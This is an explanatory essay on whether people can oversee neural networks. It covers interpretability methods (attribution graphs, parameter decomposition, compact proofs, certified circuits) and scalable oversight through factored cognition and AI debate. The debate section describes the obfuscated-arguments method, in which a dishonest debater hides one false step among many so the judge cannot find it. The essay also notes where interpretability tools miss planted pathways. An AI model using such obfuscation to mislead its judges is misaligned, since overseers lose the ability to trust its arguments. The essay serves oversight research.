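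### How errors travel between modules

Even a description that holds under the change in question is usually only approximate. Suppose each module passes a number to the next, and its description is wrong by at most $e$ for any input the reviewer gives it. Suppose too that the module multiplies an error in its input by at most $L$. A module that converts monthly income to yearly income has $L = 12$, for instance, while one that halves its input has $L = 0.5$. If $E_n$ is the total error after $n$ modules, then

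$$E_n \le L\,E_{n-1} + e.$$

The first module's input is exactly right, so $E_1 \le e$. After the second module the error is at most $e + Le$, and after the third at most $e + Le + L^2e$. Adding up the series gives

$$E_n \le e\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}\right) = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $ne$ when $L = 1$.

| Factor $L$ | 10 modules | 20 modules | 50 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5$e$ | 4.9$e$ | 5$e$ |
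| 1 | 10$e$ | 20$e$ | 50$e$ |
| 1.1 | 16$e$ | 57$e$ | 1,164$e$ |
| 1.5 | 113$e$ | 6,648$e$ | over a billion $e$ |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, however long the chain is. When $L$ is even slightly above 1, the upper limit on the total error eventually grows too large to guarantee anything useful as the chain gets longer. The actual total can be smaller than these limits because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With $L = 1$ and ten independent random errors of typical size $e$, the total is typically about 3.2$e$ instead of 10$e$. A reviewer can't rely on this cancellation if all ten descriptions share the same mistaken assumption.

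A module with a cut-off has no single useful value of $L$. If an applicant earns 40,000, the debt rule allows debts of up to 20,000. A reviewer who estimates the debts at 19,500 when they are really 19,800 still gets the right answer, but the same estimate gives the wrong answer if the debts are 20,100. It therefore makes sense to record how close each value is to a cut-off as well as which side it is on.

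Errors can also build up when researchers simplify in stages, for example from a network to a diagram of its modules, and then from the diagram to a paragraph of text. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that the total error can exceed the sum of the errors at each stage under some measures of error. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error at each stage is tiny.

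Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of cases. A first description puts the rate at 0.01%, and a second, based on the first, puts it at one in $10^{400}$. The divergence is about 0.04 for the first step and 0.09 for the second, but about 9 for the two together. The second step's divergence is small because the first description's rate is already very low. Rischel and Weichwald propose a measure for which the combined error is never more than the sum of the errors at each stage. In their example, two stages with errors of 0.2 and 0.22 have a combined error of 0.37, which is below the sum of 0.42. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves a similar limit for another measure, provided the interventions used to test each stage match those used at the next.

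All of this assumes that a change affects later modules only through the interfaces the reviewer is watching. Mueller gives an example, again from Ned Hall, where this assumption fails. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, and would have died without ducking. But it doesn't follow that the hiker would have died without the boulder, because the boulder also affects the hiker's survival directly, by creating the danger.

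A reviewer who judges both links correctly can therefore be wrong about the whole chain. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves the related result that a description can have no error on either of two successive links and still have an error across the two together. Mueller discusses one safeguard, a bottleneck, which is a part that every route from the cause to the effect must pass through. Even with a bottleneck, the reviewer has to work out the actual values at each step. Knowing that one module affects the next isn't enough, because a change may alter a module's output without moving it past the next module's cut-off.

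### What a limited reviewer needs

For separate judgements to add up to a reliable one, the division into modules has to meet four conditions:

- Small modules: the reviewer can either consider everything in a module together or write out its table. Four inputs and an incoming bit are already more than most people can relate in their heads, but 32 rows fit on a page.
- Narrow interfaces: little information passes between modules, and this includes inputs that several modules share and any side routes.
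- Bounded error growth: each module shrinks errors in its input or at least doesn't enlarge them, or else the chain is short. Values that lie close to a cut-off need extra care.
- Descriptions that hold under the change in question: someone has tested them with similar interventions, including the unusual combinations of values that these produce.

Naming the parts satisfies none of these conditions, and in Lage and colleagues' experiments names even slowed people down.

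The conditions can also conflict. Dividing the 20-input model into ten modules with two inputs each would reduce the limit from 160 rows to 80 if one bit still passed between neighbours. But if the new boundaries cut through closely connected parts and four bits had to pass, the limit would rise to 640. Doubling the number of modules would also raise the largest possible error from about 13$e$ to 113$e$ in a chain that passes numbers, with $L = 1.5$. Smaller modules therefore help only where the system already has weak connections that can serve as boundaries.

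## Whether the parts found in neural networks allow separate judgement

A neural network doesn't come with a list of modules. Its smallest ready-made parts are neurons, each of which computes one activation, but a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A reviewer who judged the neurons one by one would therefore be judging small modules that mean little by themselves. Researchers have developed methods for finding better parts, and their measurements give some idea of how well these parts meet the four conditions for separate judgement.

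### Features in place of neurons

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations at one point as a combination of features. Let $x$ be the list of activations for one token. The autoencoder computes

$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a,$$

where $a$ is a much longer list of feature strengths, and $f$ sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalising active features, so only a few features are active for any one token. Researchers then read passages that strongly activate a feature and give it a label, such as "the word *digital*".

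One can measure how much such a description leaves out by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and running the rest of the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4. When 16 million features replaced a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training computation.

A sparse autoencoder also covers only one point in the network, so it doesn't show how one set of features leads to the next. A transcoder comes closer to showing this. It takes the input of one of the multilayer networks inside a language model and predicts that network's output, again using only a few features, so its features stand for steps of the computation.

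### A graph of one answer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at one particular token. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku as well as a small research model with 18 layers. They proceed in five steps:

1. Train a transcoder whose features can contribute to every later layer. The largest had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku.
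2. Replace the model's multilayer networks with these features. In the small model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.
3. Correct the replacement for one prompt by adding the remaining errors back as constants. Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, stays fixed at its original values. The output now matches exactly, but only because of the correction, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is right.
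4. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The arrow from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the connection between them on this prompt.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least.

The last step needs a measure of indirect influence. Convert the arrows into each node to shares that add up to one, and write the shares as a matrix $P$. If one feature supplies 60% of the input to a second, which supplies half of the input to the output, this path contributes $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The sum over paths of every length is

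$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning greatly reduces how much a reader has to examine. On average, 88 features are active per token in the small model and 235 in Haiku, and before pruning, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show how the number of nodes kept depends on the graph's completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the pruned graph accounts for.

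| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A person can study 55 nodes on paper in an afternoon. But pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers also combine similar features into groups. They do this by hand because no automatic method was good enough. The groups serve as chunks and share their drawback for what-if questions, which is that a change may affect only some of the features in a group.

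In the graph for "36+59=" in Haiku, one path estimates the rough size of the sum. Another detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which means the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, setting each to the negative of its original strength, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should produce 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. A reviewer could use the graph to predict that the last digit would change and the rough size would not, but couldn't rely on it to predict the new digit.

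Labels can cause further mistakes. When the researchers labelled addition features from example passages alone, they mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for one for "sum ends in 5". Both labels fit 36+59, but if the question changes to 37+58, only a feature for "sum ends in 5" would stay active. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check because anyone can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much less precise for things like the many kinds of refusal.

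### What the graph leaves out

A graph of what happened is useful for a what-if judgement only if its arrows predict what happens after a change. To test this, the researchers disabled each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 means the graph put all the effects in the right order. That is a fairly good result, but the score ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. The researchers also kept attention fixed during the test, which nearly guarantees that direct effects will agree with the graph.

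A harder test compared how the original model and the corrected replacement responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the predicted size of the effect could become badly wrong. The model seems to behave like a chain of modules that enlarge the errors they receive. Larger transcoders reproduced the model's ordinary activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so how well a replacement reproduces what a model does is a poor guide to how well it answers what-if questions.

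Fixing attention also removes one way a change can take effect. When Haiku picks the year World War II ended from three lettered options, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the text after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that depends on where the model attends. A reviewer therefore can't use the graph to predict what would happen if 1945 moved to option C. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues have since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

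The standard graph also leaves out features that stayed inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't include the suppressed features, but they become decisive if someone replaces Jordan with the invented "Michael Batkin". To find them, the researchers had to compare the two prompts, so they ran the change before they knew which features a prediction would have required.

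Features also have more connections to one another than the graphs show. All features write to and read from the same running list of activations, called the residual stream, so almost any feature has some connection to any later one. Ameisen and colleagues checked these connections in the small model against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the strongest positive connections, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text. Such a connection does nothing on ordinary text, and leaving it out makes the graph easier to read. But an edit that activates both features could make the connection active, much like the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen planted.

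### Dividing the weights

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate the original, so its parts may not correspond to anything in the original's weights. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), looks for components that add up to the network's weights, that are as simple as possible, and of which each input needs as few as possible. Every component was as large as the whole network, which took a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore splits each weight matrix $W$ into much smaller pieces:

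$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece measures how strongly the pattern $v_c$ is present in the incoming activations and adds a proportional amount of the pattern $u_c$ to the output. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first version of the method kept the components with the highest attribution scores, while the second learns to estimate how much each piece matters.

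Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to the whole of a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. For every token, a second network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1, and the training procedure can turn the piece down to any level between $g$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 may be partly or completely off. The model's output has to stay nearly the same both when these levels are random and when an optimiser chooses them to change the output as much as possible.

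Testing combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone changes the output. A method that only removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss both, whereas they count as important when different combinations are tested.

The model ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, and on average 205 of them had some importance at any one token. To measure how much of the model's behaviour the pieces reproduce, the researchers looked for the point in the original model's training when it predicted text as well as the pieces do.

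| Pieces left on | Equivalent share of training computation |
|---|---|
| All pieces | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random levels | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 8% |

The third row applies to a reviewer who reads only the important pieces. The drop in performance is smaller than 12% suggests, because the last part of training uses a lot of compute for small improvements. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. The 12% is for a decomposition of the whole model, so it compares well with the 10% for one layer of GPT-4, although Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the measure may not be comparable between such different models.

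The pieces labelled "unimportant" are safe to ignore under random changes, but not under every change. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find the most damaging levels for these pieces, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25, so the output had little to do with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but a reviewer still needs to know which kind of change a what-if question involves.

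Overdetermination remains a problem even in an ideal decomposition. If each of the lender's rules were one piece, marking only the payment rule as important would satisfy the training requirement for Dana's application, because with that rule on, she is refused at any setting of the debt rule. Since training favors fewer important pieces, marking both would bring no benefit. A reviewer who took the marked piece to be necessary would make the same mistake Dana made with her letter.

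As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also edited parts of the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions. A successful edit is direct evidence that a person can predict the effect of a change inside a network, but we can't tell from one example how often such predictions would succeed.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

The methods so far describe a mechanism but don't guarantee that the description is adequate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions by trying to use them to prove how well a model performs. They trained 151 tiny networks, each with one attention layer and no multilayer perceptrons, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

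There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running all of them, which requires no understanding of how it works. Studying the weights showed the researchers a simple mechanism. A network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, and it copies what it attends to. For the input 10, 5, 5, 5, more than 99% of the attention goes to the 10. For 10, 9, 9, 9, the share is only

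$$\frac{3.44}{3.44 + 3} \approx 53\%.$$

Knowing how the network is built can save most of the work. For these networks, if the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is provably also right on the other inputs made from those numbers. Shorter proofs replace more of the calculation with facts about the mechanism, such as that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size and hardly on its position.

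| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't cover, so the drop from 99.9% to 70.2% measures what the description leaves out or gets wrong. The guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simple description more closely, even among proofs of about the same length, which supports this reading.

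Judging modules separately can give a weak guarantee when they share an input. Suppose one module outputs $y$ and another outputs $10 - y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 10, but a reviewer who judges them separately can guarantee only that it is at least 0, because each output can be as low as 0. This wrongly allows $y$ to be 0 in the first module and 10 in the second at the same time. One of the techniques in the shortest proofs avoids this error by moving the part of the second module that varies with $y$ into the first before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee in the last row would have been 34.9%.

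No such remedy worked for noise. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product contains one pattern about 620 times stronger than the next. Keeping only that pattern after multiplying causes little error. To shorten the proof, the researchers also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, but they then had to assume that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

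The errors didn't build up, but the researchers could show this only by multiplying out the matrices. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise stays small across a network's layers. If so, a network could meet the condition of bounded errors without any reviewer being able to establish this by judging the parts separately. The researchers suggest settling for estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case guarantees. An overseer would then have to assume that the errors aren't aligned, and a planted mechanism or a hostile user could violate that assumption.

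*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up work by Wu, Jaburi and their colleagues, treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations. The method turns an explanation into a program that computes a guarantee, then measures how tight the guarantee is and how quickly the program runs. This makes it hard to mistake a plausible story for understanding. But the test is demanding for a large language model, since the shortest proofs lost 30 points even on a network that only picks the largest of four numbers.

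### Redundant parts and rival circuits

Disabling a part may have little effect for reasons other than backup components. When Ameisen and colleagues set a group of features to zero, the output often changed too little to be informative, so they multiplied the features' original strengths by negative numbers instead. For example, reversing a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter of an acronym had only a minor effect, but multiplying its strength by −5 had a larger one.

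Some researchers suspect that the features they find capture only part of each mechanism, so some of it keeps working when those features are turned off. Features that were inactive at first may also become active in response and reduce the effect. Stronger interventions, such as multiplying a feature by −5, get around these problems, but their results may be weak evidence of what would have happened if the feature had been absent.

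Redundancy also means that there can be several explanations of the same behaviour. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues reported that several incompatible circuits can fit one behaviour. A toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* makes it easy to see how. The model has two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, an operation written $\oplus$:

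| Part | Computes |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ each |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ each |
| $v_6$ | $x_2 \oplus x_2$, which is always 0 |

The two copies of $x_1$ cancel each other, and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, so the output always equals $x_2$. The part $v_1$ reproduces this output by itself, and $v_2$ and $v_4$ reproduce it together because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Including the other such pairs, there are five circuits that match the model on every input and have no unnecessary parts.

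The smallest circuit, $v_1$, matches the model's output exactly but is a poor guide to what the model's parts do. A reviewer who relied on it would predict that switching off $v_2$ changes nothing. In the full model, however, $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, so switching off $v_2$ alone would make the output wrong whenever $x_1$ is 1. Switching off both $v_2$ and $v_3$ would make the output right again.

A stricter test removes this problem. It lets the parts outside the circuit take any combination of values that they can individually have, and requires the output to stay right. $v_1$ fails this test as a circuit, because $v_2$ might be 1 while $v_3$ is 0. The only circuit without superfluous parts that passes is $v_1$ to $v_5$. It gives the right answer about switching off $v_2$, but it contains nearly the whole model.

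*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan) builds such requirements into its search methods. For each candidate circuit, a verification program tries to prove that the circuit and the network agree on every image within a small distance of the given ones. The researchers used small image classifiers to compare this approach with an ordinary search that only tests samples.

| Network's task | Sampled circuits that hold for all nearby images | Parts, sampled | Parts, certified | Time to certify one circuit |
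|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits hold in every case by construction and need only a few more parts than the sampled ones. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second, while finding a certified one took thousands of times as much computation. A second kind of certificate covers changes to the parts outside the circuit. Of the circuits the researchers found by setting those parts to zero or to their average, only 33% to 63% still held when the parts could take other values that nearby images produce.

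Of these methods, certification comes closest to validity under intervention, because a certificate covers an exactly defined set of changes. A reviewer can rely on it completely for those changes, but not at all for any others. Verification programs can't yet handle the largest models, and the hardness results described earlier apply to finding the smallest possible circuit.

The certificates can also help establish a weaker kind of uniqueness. If adding parts never makes a valid circuit invalid, then removing parts one at a time for as long as the circuit stays valid leaves a circuit from which no combination of parts can be removed. Ordinary tests don't guarantee that adding parts preserves validity. In the toy model, adding $v_2$ to $v_1$ makes the circuit invalid. The two certificates together do guarantee it, provided that the allowed changes to the internal parts include those that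 the allowed inputs produce, and that any mixture of allowed values is also allowed. In Grant and colleagues' argument about ordinary values, the rectangle satisfied the second condition and the disc violated it.

### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction requires a translation from the network's states into simple terms. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues found that this requirement is trivial to meet if any translation is allowed.

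A network with random weights may have learned nothing about loans and still have different activations for every application. An unrestricted translation could list all these states and label each one "fails the payment rule" or "passes the payment rule", as the lender's program would have decided. The description would look faithful, even though the list would supply the program's decisions and the network would only give each application a different state.

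The natural reply is to limit the translation, for instance to a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off. How strict to be is partly a matter of judgement, because too strict a limit rules out mechanisms the network uses in a complicated form, while too loose a limit lets in mechanisms it doesn't have. Testing on new cases and new interventions gives some protection, since a list of states would fail on applications that weren't used to write it. More flexible translations can still pass some of these tests, so a reviewer should know how complicated the translation is before trusting a high score.

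In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also require more than matching outputs. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This rules out an explanation that reaches the same output by a different method. But whether a step matches still depends on how one compares a description in words with a list of activations, so the translation between the two still has to be limited.

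### What partial understanding can do

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. Nobody has established this, but many uses of these methods require much less. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs to generate hypotheses about particular steps, such as one feature activating another, which they then test by intervention. Even rough labels helped them find structure.

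That defence is convincing as long as somebody can run the intervention. A graph with 70% completeness can direct a reviewer to a handful of changes worth trying out of an enormous number, and wrong guesses waste only some computing time. The defence is weaker when a reviewer has to rely on the graph alone. An arrow in the graph is then some evidence that a route exists, but because of the error terms, the fixed attention and the inactive features, a missing arrow is little evidence that there is none. One of the researchers' examples was an obscurely spelled request for password-stealing software, the kind of prompt an overseer would particularly want explained. Almost all the nodes on the request itself were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

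Neither the 0.72 correlation nor the guarantees of Gross and colleagues show whether people predict interventions better when they can see a decomposition. The correlation compares a computed score with measured effects, and the guarantees come from programs. Sparse autoencoders did not help an AI predictor in the CHIVE experiments, but those experiments concerned changes to the prompt, not to internal parts.

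Haiku's addition would suit an experiment with people. Participants could predict the model's answer after a stated change to its internal features. Half would have the graph, half would have only the addition problem and the original answer, and all would get the same amount of time. The researchers could make each change in the model to find the correct result, and could score separately whether participants predicted that the answer would change, which digit would change, and what the new digit would be. The results for 98 and 91 suggest that the graph would help most with predicting which digit would change and least with predicting the new digit.

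## Dividing the review among several people

The job of reviewing a network might be divisible even if the network itself has no clean parts. A supervisor can split a large question into small ones, give each to a different person and combine the answers, so that nobody has to keep the whole problem in mind.

Researchers call this factored cognition. They keep splitting a question into smaller pieces until someone who sees only one piece can answer that piece. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, Beth Barnes explained how a developer could automate the approach. A first model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person can then pass small tasks to that model while solving a larger one, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together. After enough rounds, one model does the work of many people who each split a task and pass the pieces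 to others.

When several people review a what-if question, the supervisor should divide the altered computation among them without dividing the change itself. If one reviewer considers Dana's application with only a clean record and another with only low debts, both will correctly predict a refusal, and the supervisor may miss that the two changes together get her approved. Instead, one reviewer can apply the payment rule to the application with both changes, another can apply the debt rule to it, and a third can combine the results.

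### Film reviews judged one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each of 51 reviews, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and choosing short quotations to support them. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument.

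Each judge assessed one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The researchers collected at least four judgements of each step and accepted a claim only if every step passed. For comparison, other judges saw the claim alone, or the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

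| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would be right 51% of the time. The accuracy figures are also inflated, because the researchers chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data, and did so separately for each row. The judges in the first row had no evidence, yet they reached 55%. With three other rules, accuracy in the last row was 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought says the results don't show whether splitting a claim into subclaims works better than giving quotations alone.

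The experts who read the whole reviews supplied the correct answers, and no group of ordinary judges read everything, so nobody can tell how much dividing the reviews reduced accuracy. A review might run to 5,000 characters, which takes a few minutes to read.

To find the causes of errors, the researchers used a rule that passed 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In 8 of the 9 false claims, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing, and 8 of the 9 also had a single step that was too complex. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Details throughout the review made this clear, but the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation. Indirect evidence was a common problem with true claims. For example, a critic can spend two paragraphs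 describing what makes a film avant-garde without using the word. Mistakes by the experts also contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections.

Many of these errors resemble what happens when a module doesn't receive all the information it needs. Judges needed information from the whole text, but the interface limited them to a few hundred characters.

If every step must pass, longer arguments would be less likely to pass. Arguments in the last row had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true ones passed. If steps pass independently, each passes about 81% of the time, and a true claim with 20 such steps would pass 1.5% of the time. A more lenient rule would let through more true claims, but also more false ones.

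All of Ought's claims were about the content of a text. A what-if question about a model could be harder to divide among reviewers, because a change can bring in details that no one thought worth quoting for the original case.

### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one of them is wrong. A reviewer who checks five random steps finds the error 5% of the time. If the reviewer started out thinking there was a 50% chance of such an error, five clean checks lower this only to 49%. The reviewer has to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

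A supervisor could give each step of an argument to a different person. But if a correct argument has 100 steps and each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a correct step, at least one will object 63% of the time.

Random checks work much better when a false conclusion requires many errors. If 20 of the 100 steps are wrong, five checks find at least one error 68% of the time.

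### Letting an opponent point to the error

Checking is easy if someone can point to the error. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. Each debater can focus on a weak point in the other's argument, then on a weak point in the reply, until the disagreement is small enough for the person to settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

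Debate can also address what-if questions. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that Dana would have got the loan if her record had been clean. The other, Bob, says Dana would still have failed the debt rule, and Alice denies it. The judge checks whether Dana's debts exceed half her income. Her debts are 30,000 and her income is 40,000, so the judge decides for Bob.

A judge who settles one point this way doesn't necessarily understand the whole answer. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a research programme on debates between AI systems with a human moderator. The hope is that whenever people rely on an answer, a human has fully understood why it is correct. In the software example, by contrast, the judge has to trust that the opponent would have pointed out any other error.

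### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of a debate a judge must read. They describe a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final output, he can name that gate instead.
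3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then reads its value and its two inputs, and checks them.

It takes $\log_2 s$ bits to name one of $s$ gates, so the judge reads at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. If a large network's run takes ten trillion gates, it is about 47.

Their main theorem covers a far wider range of questions. If the judge reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, a debate can settle exactly the questions in a class called PSPACE/poly. This class contains every question that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, however long it takes. (The "poly" allows some extra information prepared in advance for each input length.) The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, but this leaves out the constant in front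 of the logarithm. If the circuit has $n^3$ gates, for example, the formula's limit is about 63 bits, which is still very little.

The theorem covers what-if questions about a network. Alice writes out how the network would run with a stated change, and Bob points to a mistake in what she wrote. The theorem also covers the harder question of whether any change to the inputs would flip the output.

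However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error, and that the judge follows a fixed rule without making mistakes. The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort, since a person who reads the name of a gate still has to find it in the circuit and know what it should do.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes another version of debate, called "doubly efficient", that needs only realistic amounts of computing. The debaters' work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and the judge answers only a small share of the questions that arise in the computation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a debater has to write out the complete argument, with every step in a form that a person could judge. That is impractical for very long arguments.

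### Errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which both the debaters and the judges were people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error when neither side knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The method is to choose a subclaim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim $F$. They pick a statement $A$ that could equally well be true or false, and argue:

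- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these is false. It is the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true. The debater can split each statement again in a similar way, using new statements with unknown truth values. This gives four statements, still with only one false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and even the person who built the argument may not know which one is false.

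An honest opponent can only say that the conclusion is false and that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is right.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody can find them. A dishonest debater picks a value $X$ and argues that the number has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent can't tell which without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics arguments worried them more because those arguments looked like honest ones.

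The same argument works for a what-if claim about a model. Someone who says that no prompt will make a model reveal a password can divide the prompts into two groups and claim that neither contains a prompt that does. An opponent may have good reason to suspect that such a prompt exists, for instance because similar models have one, but still not know which group to search.

When the question states a specific change, the debaters can run it and compare the result with each step of the argument. Obfuscation is therefore mainly a danger when the question covers many changes or nobody can run the change.

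### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that an honest opponent can win without finding the error in the other side's argument. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and supports it, while Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw from Bob's probability gives "yes" or "no", and Alice gets a small reward if it agrees with her.
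2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subquestions.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to the subquestions.
4. Another random draw picks one combination. An agreed rule turns it into an answer to the question. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The size of the difference determines the amount.
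5. Alice chooses one subquestion, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. When the question is simple enough, a human judge answers it. Alice gains or loses according to how this answer compares with Bob's last probability.

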